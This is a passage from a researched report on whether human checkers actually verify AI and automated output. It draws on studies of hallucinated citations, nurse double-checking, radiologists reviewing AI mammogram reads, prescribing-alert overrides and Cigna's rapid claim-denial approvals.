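A reference to a real paper can also be wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each named a real paper with a working identifier in about 77 per cent of responses. Opus listed the authors correctly for 79 per cent of those papers, and Sonnet for only 29 per cent. In the incorrect lists, the first author was typically right and the model had invented the others. Other models gave a real title with an identifier that led to an unrelated paper, in one case an article on orthodontics. A checker who only searches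 for the title would miss both kinds of mistake. No model got every detail right in more than 54.6 per cent of its responses. Newer models have since replaced all of the leading ones tested.

Rates also vary widely between tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which 13 models each hallucinated between 14 and 95 per cent of their citations. It also cites an audit of 17,842 papers from leading conferences on language technology, in which the share containing a hallucinated reference rose from 0.28 per cent in 2024 to 2.59 per cent in 2025. Expert reviewers had approved all of these papers, which suggests that reviewers do not reliably open the references.

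### Whether cited sources support the claims

AI research tools search the web before they answer, so their links usually lead to real pages, but those pages may not support the claims. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that the summaries above Google's search results cite credible sources, but that nearly one claim in nine is unsupported. Although an unsupported claim may still be true, a reader cannot confirm it from the cited source. If a memo with ten claims had the same rate, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one unsupported claim would be about 69 per cent.

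Software can also look for such claims. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) had eight models judge citations from "deep research" tools, which search many pages and write a report. F1 scores for judging whether the source supported the claim ranged from 0.65 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since superseded. The differences were small enough to be due to chance, so an office may gain little by paying for the most expensive judge. If a judge with an F1 of 0.75 wrongly approved as many citations as it wrongly rejected, a quarter of the citations it approved would not support their claims.

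The researchers deliberately chose difficult citations. The link worked for 98.4 per cent of them and the page was relevant for 79.3 per cent, but only 18.4 per cent supported the claim. At least 60.9 per cent therefore led to a relevant page that did not support the claim. A hurried checker could open such a page, see the right topic and mark the claim as confirmed. Nair's form would make that mistake harder, because the checker has to give the exact passage that supports the claim, and the page has none.

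## Experiments on people who must check or justify

Priya Nair's form requires an exact passage on the assumption that people look more carefully when they have to write something down. Researchers have tested that assumption in large trials in American doctors' offices, but those trials were about antibiotics and medical tests, not AI.

### Doctors who had to write a reason

Colds, flu and most cases of bronchitis come from viruses, which antibiotics do not kill. Many doctors prescribe antibiotics for them despite knowing this. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013) describes a plan to discourage the practice. When a doctor orders an antibiotic for one of these illnesses, an alert summarises the guideline and asks for a reason in the doctor's own words. It warns that the reason will go into the patient's record,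 where colleagues can read it. If the doctor leaves the box empty, the record will state "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". A doctor who cancels the order does not have to give a reason.

Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, first tried the alert on 28 clinicians at one Chicago clinic. They also tested a list of alternative treatments and a monthly email that compared each clinician with the lowest prescribers. Each clinician received a random combination of the three measures, or none. Overall, antibiotic prescribing for these illnesses fell from 24.7 to 5.2 per cent of visits, but clinicians who had to give reasons did no better than the rest (odds ratio 0.98, where 1 means no difference).

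This null result is weak evidence against the alert. The clinicians wrote only 46 such prescriptions during the trial year, and the plausible range for the odds ratio was 0.42 to 2.29, so the alert could have more than halved the odds of a prescription or more than doubled them. All the clinicians had also taken a short course on the guidelines, knew that researchers were counting their prescriptions, and worked alongside colleagues in the other groups. Persell and colleagues suspect a Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because someone is studying them, and this would have left the alert little to improve.

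The main trial, also published in 2016, assigned whole practices to the measures so that clinicians in different groups did not share a building. It covered 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles and lasted 18 months. Researchers then ended the measures and followed the practices for another year. The table gives the share of visits for these illnesses that ended in an antibiotic prescription. The last two columns are follow-up figures from CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*. The follow-up used a separate statistical model, which is probably why its first figures differ slightly from the trial's last ones.

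| Practices | Start of trial | Month 18 | Measures switched off | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Written reason | 23.2% | 5.2% | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Comparison emails | 19.9% | 3.7% | 4.8% | 6.3% |

Antibiotic prescribing fell by 11.0 percentage points in the control practices, so most of the improvement would probably have happened without the alert. It fell by a further 7.0 points (plausible range 2.9 to 9.1) in the practices with the alert, or about 70 fewer prescriptions for every 1,000 patients with a cold or a similar illness.

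Doctors could have avoided the alert by entering a different diagnosis, such as sinusitis, for which an antibiotic is sometimes appropriate. Researchers looked for this in the Chicago pilot and found no sign of it.

A year after the alert was removed, the practices that had used it were no longer reliably better than the control practices, while those that had received the emails still were. The researchers suggested that doctors may quickly notice when an alert stops appearing, and that the emails may have made careful prescribing part of how doctors saw themselves. Doctors do not seem to have formed a lasting habit from writing the justifications.

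### The effect of writing and the effect of being seen

The 7 points could have several causes. In the trial's protocol, Persell and colleagues list three: the alert reminds doctors of the guideline, shows their reasons to colleagues, and makes prescribing more work than not prescribing. In *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a review of 17 studies, Wang and Groene (2020) classify the alert as a change in effort, not as social influence. The antibiotic trials can't separate the effect of writing a reason from the effect of being seen by colleagues, because they had neither a group whose reasons stayed private nor a group whose orders colleagues could see without a written reason.

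Some indirect evidence helps separate the effect of social influence from that of effort. The comparison emails required no writing and reduced prescribing by 5.2 points relative to the control practices, so social influence can work alone. However, the emails told doctors how they compared with colleagues, which is different from showing colleagues what they had done. One American hospital tested something closer to effort alone when it began to require doctors who wanted to repeat a recent CT scan to pick a reason from a menu. The share of these orders that doctors dropped rose only from 6.1 to 7.5 per cent. Effort alone may therefore achieve little, although choosing from a menu takes less thought than writing a sentence, and ordering a scan is a different decision from prescribing an antibiotic.

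A later trial found that a written reason can improve the record more than the decision. In *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024) compared 30 clinics that used similar alerts with 30 whose staff received only a short course. One alert appeared when a clinician ordered a PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer, for a man aged 76 or over. After 18 months, the clinics with alerts ordered 8.7 fewer tests per 100 men per year than they would have if they had followed the comparison clinics' trend. Most of that difference arose because testing increased in the comparison clinics while it stayed almost level in the clinics with alerts.

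Another alert targeted urine tests for older women without a specific symptom. The rate of such tests fell by 5.5 per 100 relative to the comparison clinics. But the researchers counted a test as unnecessary if the record contained no suitable reason for it, so a clinician could improve the figure by ordering the same test and entering a diagnosis. Persell and colleagues concede that the alert made clinicians document more of their reasons but may not have made them order fewer tests. Among all older women, whether tested or not, the number of urinalyses fell by only 1.0 per 100.

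After the researchers switched these alerts off, PSA testing rose again in the clinics that had used them, but the difference in urine tests lasted, according to HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025). That difference may have lasted because clinicians had got used to entering a reason. *Electronic Health Record Nudges and Health Care Quality and Outcomes*, a review of 54 randomised trials in primary care, likewise found that prompts and similar measures in record systems made notes more complete and accurate but had less consistent effects on other aspects of care.

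An employer who introduces a form for AI output should therefore consider which choice the form makes easier. In the antibiotic trial, doctors had to explain themselves only if they made the doubtful choice. If an insurer asks Nair for a reason only when she corrects the AI's memo, agreeing with the memo becomes easier because she doesn't have to explain it. A form that also requires a passage and a reason for every claim she confirms avoids this bias, but takes longer to fill in.

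### Two nurses checking the same drugs

In an independent double-check, two nurses separately confirm details such as the drug and the dose before a patient receives it. A randomised trial published in March 2026 tested whether this finds more errors than a single check. The researchers recruited 82 nurses from two children's hospitals to work in pairs in 41 two-hour simulated sessions. Each pair used both methods, in random order, while preparing sets of drugs in which the researchers had planted errors. The nurses had 640 chances to catch an error in 1,160 doses.

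| Nurses | Errors found, single check | Errors found, double-check |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% |

After statistical adjustment, nurses found 11 per cent more errors overall with double-checking. The whole benefit came from the experienced nurses, who found 26 per cent more. The less experienced nurses showed no sign of improvement, and their apparent drop from 73 to 67 per cent was small enough to be due to chance.

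Even the overall gain is smaller than two independent checkers would achieve. A nurse working alone missed 33.7 per cent of the errors. Two such nurses who erred independently would both miss 0.337 × 0.337, or about 11 per cent, but the double-checks missed 22.3 per cent. If each nurse in a pair worked as well as she would have alone, their misses must have had a correlation of about 0.49. Alternatively, the nurses may have checked less well because there were two of them.

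The trial found evidence for the second explanation, social loafing, in which people put in less effort when they share a task. Less experienced nurses found 26 per cent more errors when they were the only checker than when they went first in a double-check. They may have relied on the colleague checking after them. An independent check, in which the second nurse does not see the first one's result, does not prevent this, because the first nurse still knows that there will be a second.

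Double-checking also took about five minutes longer for each set of drugs (plausible range two to eight). The researchers concluded that double-checking may be unsuitable for every drug as a general rule, and that hospitals might do better to train nurses to check well alone. That seems right for a ward staffed mainly by new nurses. For a few dangerous drugs and an experienced pair, a rise from 63 to 82 per cent could easily justify the extra five minutes.

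How an office organises and records its checks may affect loafing. In 1981 Kipling Williams, Stephen Harkins and Bibb Latané asked students to shout as loudly as they could, alone and in groups, and found that the loafing disappeared when the students believed that the experimenters could always identify each person's contribution. Recording each checker's findings separately makes contributions identifiable, unlike putting two signatures under one result. Random second checks might also help, because Nair would not know which of her memos Tom Okafor would re-check. The nurses' trial did not test separate records or random second checks.

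### A radiologist checking an AI or a colleague

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studied primed checks on the mammograms (breast X-rays) of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader, either a commercial AI system or one of five radiologists, marked anything suspicious. Four other radiologists served as second readers and could accept or dismiss each mark or add their own. The researchers randomly assigned who read each case first and whether the second reader was told if that was the AI or a radiologist.

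The final decision was correct for 80.8 per cent of breasts when the AI read first and 85.0 per cent when a radiologist did. The study's abstract gives these figures as the first readers' accuracy, but its results section shows that they are for the decisions after the second reading. In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers flagged and specificity is the share of healthy breasts cleared.

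| | AI first | Radiologist first |
|---|---|---|
| First reader's accuracy | 74.0% | 84.5% |
| Final accuracy | 80.8% | 85.0% |
| First reader's specificity | 71.5% | 84.5% |
| Final specificity | 79.5% | 83.6% |
| First reader's sensitivity | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| Final sensitivity | 85.2% | 90.7% |

Most of the gap in final accuracy came from the AI's false alarms. On its own, the AI found nearly as many cancers as the radiologists but wrongly flagged many more healthy breasts, partly because the researchers had set its threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity. The second readers removed enough of these false alarms to shrink the gap in accuracy from 10.5 points to 4.2. Of the remaining 4.2 points, about three came from healthy breasts they still flagged and about one from cancers they missed.

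Greater deference to the AI does not explain the gap. If the radiologists had trusted the AI more than they trusted their colleagues, its errors should have gone uncorrected at the second reading more often, but Sossavi and colleagues found the opposite. Among first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the reading had come from the AI.

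Second readers may even have deferred too little to the AI. They dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked, and none that a radiologist had marked. The AI read first in about 184 readings of breasts with cancer, so accepting those 13 marks would have raised the final sensitivity from 85 to about 92 per cent, slightly above the figure for cases that a radiologist read first. In six of the 13 dismissals, the second reader did not know that the marks came from an AI, so prejudice against machines cannot fully explain them. The researchers suggest that the many false alarms may have overloaded the readers, or that some marks were too large or too small to draw attention to the tumour.

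Across both groups, second readers still left 201 of the first readers' 394 false alarms in place and failed to find 32 of the 52 cancers that the first readers had missed. Some of this may be deference to the first reader, but measuring it would have required a third group of cases in which the second reader saw no marks. Without that group, the results don't show how many of the 201 false alarms the second readers would have raised anyway.

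Second readers corrected more errors when they knew who the first reader was (19.1 per cent by the study's own measure) than when they did not (13.6 per cent). These percentages are hard to reconcile with the study's counts of individual readings, in which second readers corrected 213 of 446 errors (48 per cent), so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

Other radiologists have deferred to AI far more. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms while seeing ratings they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI rating was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Even among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82 to about 45 per cent. The second readers in Sossavi's study had received a summary of how accurate their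 AI was and how it typically failed, which may be why they were more sceptical.

Sossavi and colleagues estimate that, at the rate of cancer in ordinary screening, 208 of every 1,000 women would be recalled for further tests if this AI went first, compared with 168 if a radiologist did. The number is higher with the AI first because it made many more errors, even though the second check was better at correcting AI errors than human ones.

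### Answering for the process or for the outcome

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that whether accountability makes people take more care depends on what they must answer for, to whom, and when they learn that they must. Under outcome accountability, Nair would be in trouble if her recommendation about Dana Holt turned out to be wrong. Under process accountability, she would have to explain how she had reached it, whether or not it turned out well.

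Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose view they do not know. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to move towards it, and those who have already committed to an opinion tend to look for arguments to defend it.

The doctors in the antibiotic trial knew what their audience wanted because they had just read it in the alert. Conforming helped patients because the guideline was right. But an assessor who knows that their manager wants to clear a backlog may conform by approving the AI's memo. Another reason to fill in a verification record while checking, as Nair does, is that someone who completes it after deciding has a motive to defend the decision.

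In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. Students carried out a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes gave an instruction that more reliable instruments contradicted. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions than students who were not accountable for anything.

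The same group had less encouraging results in a small experiment with professional pilots, published in 1998. Telling pilots that they were accountable made no measurable difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Perhaps professional pilots already assume that they are answerable for a flight, so an extra instruction adds little. The same could be true of nurses and lawyers.

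Some evidence also favours judging people by outcomes. Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) ran a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants. Those held accountable for the accuracy of their forecasts did better than those held accountable for their methods, and the gap widened over time. But forecasters find out whether they were right, whereas Nair may never learn that a claim she confirmed was false, because Holt might not appeal. Where errors stay hidden, an employer has little choice but to judge the process, unless it plants errors to see whether checkers catch them.

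### Showing the evidence or asking for a decision first

An organisation can also change what the checker sees. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims of the kind fact-checkers examine, each with an AI system's verdict of true or false and its stated certainty. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Two documents with the evidence were one click away on the same screen. For each claim, participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

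Nearly two-thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the evidence was behind links to outside websites, and people opened a source only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. Putting the source passage next to the claim seems to be an easy way to get people to look at it, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

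Looking at the documents often did not stop participants from using wrong verdicts. They used 35.7 per cent of the wrong verdicts, compared with 73.4 per cent of the correct ones. Among participants who also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty, only 55 to 57 per cent opened every document, compared with 83 per cent of those who saw no explanation. The three groups accepted wrong verdicts at similar rates, so opening more documents did not noticeably protect people. In a system log, most participants would still have appeared to have checked well. Every participant had access to the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how many more wrong verdicts people would have accepted without it.

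Citations also help more than explanations or warnings. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues found that people rely less on wrong answers when an AI system cites its sources or visibly contradicts itself. Explanations without sources can make people rely more on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because an explained answer feels complete. General warnings had the weakest effects. In one experiment, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail were more promising and improved error detection in three kinds of task. For Nair, "this system misses scanned letters" would probably be more useful than "AI can make mistakes".

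These experiments may make citations look better than they are in practice. The researchers who recorded the 22 to 28 per cent figure had checked that the linked sources contained correct information, but real AI citations often fail to support the claim.

Another approach is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer, as Nair does when she writes down her first estimate. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to make meals healthier by replacing ingredients, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose first and could then revise. Others had to wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but people still accepted some of them.

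People least liked the most effective designs, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. An employer could make the step compulsory, but an assessor who resents it could spend two seconds typing "payments continue, 60 per cent" on each file, and the record would look the same as Nair's.

### From short tasks to routine work

Errors are far more common in these experiments than at work. The nurses met more than one planted error for every two doses. In the mammography study, 39 per cent of the women had cancer, against about 0.6 per cent in ordinary screening. People who keep finding errors have a reason to keep looking. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested the effect of rarity in 2005 by asking volunteers to search for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only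 one in a hundred did.

The catch rates of 66 or 78 per cent are therefore probably too high for a ward or an office where nearly everything is correct. Comparisons between groups are more likely to hold, since both groups faced the same unusual conditions, but they could change too. A two-hour session is too short to show whether, after months of correct doses, social loafing would get worse or a second nurse would matter more because the first had stopped paying attention.

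The antibiotic trials are a better guide to routine practice because they ran for 12 or 18 months with real patients. However, the participants were paid volunteers who knew that someone was counting their prescriptions. In the Chicago pilot, the four clinicians who received only the short course reduced their antibiotic prescribing from 12.3 to 3.4 per cent of visits. With so few people, the drop could be due to chance, but it could also reflect how much careful people improve when they know they are being studied.

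Experiments are also poor at measuring how often people skip a check. A nurse in a simulation has been asked to check drugs and has time to do it, so she has little reason to sign for a check she has not made. She may have a good reason to do so on a short-staffed ward, when a patient is in pain and her colleague is busy at another bed.

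## Health care: the check on paper and the check that was done

Many hospitals have required a second nurse's signature for certain drugs for decades, and prescribing software has long prompted doctors for a reason when they override a warning. Researchers have observed staff on the wards and read patients' notes to find out whether the recorded check, or the promised follow-up, took place. Their results suggest what may happen to forms like Priya Nair's once they become routine.

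### Watching nurses check

For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021), observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The observers noted whether a second nurse checked each dose and whether that check was independent or primed. A reviewer who did not know which doses a second nurse had checked then compared the observations with the medical records to find errors.

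The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses.

| Check that nurses made | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Compliance was about 94 per cent if all completed double-checks are counted, but 1 per cent if only independent checks are. The nurses knew they were being watched, which may have made them more compliant than usual, but it is hard to see why they would have checked more independently when unobserved.

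The primed checks had no measurable benefit. When the hospital required double-checking, the odds of an error were about the same whether or not it was done (odds ratio 0.89, plausible range 0.65 to 1.21). A moderate benefit is still possible, because the range includes a 35 per cent reduction in the odds and there were only 231 doses without a complete check for comparison. The 36 independent checks were too few to show whether independence would have helped, as it did for experienced nurses in the 2026 simulation trial.

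Nurses could choose whether to ask a colleague to check the other 1,577 doses, and they did so for 416. The odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for these doses than for those that one nurse checked alone (plausible range 5 to 46 per cent), and the potential harm was also lower. Nurses may pay more attention to a check they have asked for, or those who ask may be more careful in general. The plausible ranges for required and optional checks overlap so much that the study does not establish that either works better.

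Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per thousand doses. An older study, cited in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, did find fewer errors with double-checking, 2.12 per thousand doses compared with 2.98 when one nurse checked. If those checks had also taken 6.4 minutes each, preventing one error would have taken about 124 hours of checking. That could be worthwhile for a drug that can kill a child, but it would hardly be worthwhile for paracetamol.

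### Why the second check becomes a formality

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) helps explain why nurses check this way. One of the researchers, a children's pharmacist, spent 230 hours observing three children's wards in the north of England. The hospitals required independent second checks for most medicines. In practice, a nurse would hold up a bottle and say something like "that's paracetamol, I want 3ml", and a colleague would say yes or no.

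Two nurses had to sign for each dose, and primed checking was a quick way to get the second signature. Sutherland and colleagues call it "performative at best". Nurses had too little time, and often no colleague was free. Some also thought the check was pointless for a familiar drug and patient. One said of a dose she had given for three shifts, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Skipping the repeat check would save effort, but if the dose was wrong on Wednesday, the nurse would repeat the error.

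A barcode system was supposed to enforce the check by matching the drug to the patient's wristband. But printers broke down, other staff took the laptops, and spilled medicine made labels unreadable. One nurse said she would override the scanner and sign by hand to avoid delaying a patient's care. A pharmacy manager said some ward managers liked having the system's data. Those managers would have learned from it how often nurses scanned a barcode, but little about how nurses checked the drugs they signed for by hand.

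The study covered only three wards and did not measure whether primed checks let more errors through, but its explanation fits wider research. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and identified interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse as common obstacles. Nurses also skipped checks they considered unnecessary. Junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation, which could make even a careful check less useful.

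Estimates of how often nurses make the required checks range from about half the time to almost always. Some of this variation may arise because researchers count different things. Zhao and colleagues point out that many studies measure adherence by whether someone documented a second check, which does not show that the check was independent. Reminders, training with feedback and barcode audits improved adherence in some studies, but only four of the 14 studies tested such measures. The reviewers recommend that hospitals define an independent check and require it mainly for riskier drugs.

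Simulations show that a check can fail even when two people carry it out. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, teams treating a simulated child in an emergency made 29 errors that nurses could still have corrected when they double-checked the drugs, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step together and did not notice the error. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, an exercise in giving opioids safely, staff completed a median of one of the seven steps in the double-check. The step completed most often was checking the dose, which 48 per cent did.

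### What doctors write when they override a warning

Prescribing software warns doctors about problems such as an allergy or a pair of drugs that should not be combined. Doctors can usually override the warning, but many systems prompt them for a reason. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined all such warnings at two hospitals in Riyadh between June 2015 and December 2017. The software produced more than 4.4 million warnings, and staff overrode 95.2 per cent of them.

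When staff overrode a warning, the software showed them a menu of reasons and then a box for typing an explanation. In all, 37.7 per cent of overrides were recorded with no reason selected. In another 43 per cent, staff chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that a doctor overrode the warning. About four in five records therefore contained no explanation. Staff typed something in only 0.3 per cent of cases, and 68 per cent of these entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

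Most of the decisions may nevertheless have been sound. Two pharmacists examined the patients' notes for 307 overrides and judged 79 per cent of them appropriate. Many warnings were a nuisance. Four in five were about duplicate drugs, and a doctor who combined tablets of different strengths for a single dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, could trigger several. For inpatients, the software produced more than three warnings for every drug ordered. Writing a thoughtful reason each time would have left doctors little time for patients.

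Allergy warnings were rarer and more important. The pharmacists judged nearly half of the allergy overrides in their sample (35 of 74) to be inappropriate. They had to go back to the patients' notes to identify these, because a justified override and a dangerous one could both carry the reason "physician approved override". For most overrides, the reason field had neither made anyone explain the decision nor helped others reconstruct it.

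The alert in the antibiotic trials, which did reduce prescribing, appeared only for particular illnesses and warned doctors that colleagues could read their reasons. These differences may matter more than the text box.

But fewer warnings do not guarantee better decisions. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) studied 36 American primary care practices whose software had already been adjusted to reduce false alarms about drug interactions. Prescribers there still overrode 60 per cent of the warnings. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode warnings most often, 496 in all, and judged 158 (just under a third) inappropriate. In 45 of these, the drug combination could cause a sharp fall in blood pressure. The proportion of inappropriate overrides may be lower among prescribers in general, because the sample came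 from the heaviest overriders.

Results also vary widely between hospitals and types of warning. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found override rates between 46 and 96 per cent. Depending on the study, reviewers judged 29 to 100 per cent of the overrides appropriate. A high override rate is therefore weak evidence that the staff are careless or the software is poor.

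### Whether the promised monitoring took place

One of the most common reasons prescribers give for overriding a warning is a promise to monitor the patient, such as by ordering a blood test. Slight and colleagues checked whether prescribers kept such promises. They read the patients' notes for the 338 overrides they had judged appropriate and looked for the action each reason implied. For warfarin, for example, the prescriber had to order a clotting test within three weeks.

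| Reason selected | Overrides | Notes supported the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 43 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated the combination | 78 | 63 (81%) |
| "Other", with no explanation | 80 | 70 (88%) |

The promise to monitor would look best to an auditor who read only the reasons, but the notes confirmed it least often. The researchers found a possible justification in the notes for 88 per cent of the unexplained overrides, which would look worst to that auditor. This difference arises partly because it is easier to find a possible justification after the event than a particular test ordered by a deadline. Some patients may also have had their tests elsewhere. Even so, a promise to monitor is poor evidence that prescribers will do it when they can make the promise with one click and nobody follows it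 up.

Overall, the prescribers carried out the appropriate action after 214 of the 338 reasonable overrides. The other 158 overrides were inappropriate, so only 43 per cent of all 496 were both reasonable and properly followed up.

A hospital could make the promise more useful by having its software prepare the order for a blood test when a doctor chooses "will monitor", and alert someone if no result arrives in time. The software in this study already let prescribers order follow-up tests when they overrode a warning, so offering the test was not enough on its own. An insurer has the same problem when an assessor writes "will ask the clinic for the attendance sheet" and closes the file.

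### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

A system log can also show that a check was too fast to be real. In March 2023 a ProPublica investigation by Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong described a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", at the American health insurer Cigna. Software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is one that Cigna accepts for the test or treatment. If it is not, the claim goes to one of the company's doctors, known as medical directors, to approve the denial.

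According to internal documents that the reporters obtained, these doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. They approved denials in batches, so the average is not the time they spent looking at each claim. At that rate, a batch of 50 would take a minute. One former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit," and that a batch took about ten seconds.

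Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received one of these denials for a $350 vitamin D test. The letter, signed by a medical director, said the test was not medically necessary. Van Terheyden could not have known from the signature that the same director had denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month. An outside reviewer later found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The signed letter attested to a medical judgment, but Cigna's own productivity figures cast doubt on it. Cigna compiled those figures in monthly scorecards to track how many claims its doctors processed, and outsiders learned of the scorecards only because someone showed them to reporters.

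Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx was designed to speed up payment of routine claims and that no patient was denied care, because the reviews took place after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing setting out both sides' positions in a later lawsuit, Cigna said that the 1.2-second figure was inaccurate. It said that its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial.

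If the figure is right, the doctors cannot have read each patient's file. The figure does not show how many denials were wrong, because a simple rule can correctly identify a claim that the policy does not cover. Appeals would not show this either, since Cigna had estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal. Time records are also better at exposing missing checks than at confirming real ones, because if Cigna required five minutes per claim, some doctors might wait five minutes without reading the file.

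### What courts and legislators have done since

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) set out which of their legal claims could proceed. The judge had to assume at that stage that most of the patients' allegations were true, so he did not decide whether doctors had spent 1.2 seconds on each insurance claim.

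Under the patients' insurance plans, a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had complied because its doctors approved the denials. The judge rejected this reading of the plans, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law also allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. The judge wrote that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request, as the patients alleged, could not even oversee the algorithm, so he did not accept their sign-off as grounds for dismissing the case.

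Cigna's records also helped the company. One of its medical officers stated under oath that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that the files of three of the six patients contained no such letters. Those three patients had no contrary evidence, so the judge ruled that they could not pursue the claims about PxDx. He also dismissed the patients' claims for the unpaid benefits. Cigna says this was because they could not identify anything in their plans that required it to pay. The complaint about how Cigna had made the decisions survived.

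The case is still far from a verdict. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides filed in August, two patients remained as plaintiffs and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Under the proposed timetable, the two sides would still be arguing in March 2027 over whether the patients can represent others whose claims Cigna denied in the same way. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that another insurer, UnitedHealth, has had to hand over internal information in a lawsuit about an algorithm called nH Predict. These lawsuits may let outsiders reconstruct how the companies made their decisions, but only after years of litigation.

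Some legislators have acted faster. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, prohibits insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. It reserves that decision for licensed professionals and requires insurers to let regulators inspect the software. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each such denial individually, without relying solely on someone else's recommendation. NFP, an insurance broker, describes bills in other states and a Senate committee report that linked insurers' software to a surge in denials of post-hospital care.

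Neither the California law nor the Arizona law sets a minimum time for a review. Cigna already maintained that its doctors reviewed each denial, so the laws' effect will depend largely on whether regulators ask for evidence beyond the doctor's signature, such as a record of which documents the doctor opened.

### How far this applies to generative AI

None of this evidence comes from language models. Prescribing warnings follow fixed rules, and Cigna says PxDx does too. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The company also says that AI does not power PxDx, in a public statement that appears in InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*.

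Doctors who get prescribing warnings are also in a different position from reviewers of an AI draft. A doctor has already chosen a drug when the warning appears, so overriding it means keeping that choice. Nair receives the AI system's recommendation before deciding, and accepting it takes the least effort. The 95 per cent override rate in Riyadh is therefore no evidence that reviewers would resist a bad AI memo. Cigna's process is closer to Nair's situation, although its software is simpler, because its doctors received a proposed denial and only had to approve it.

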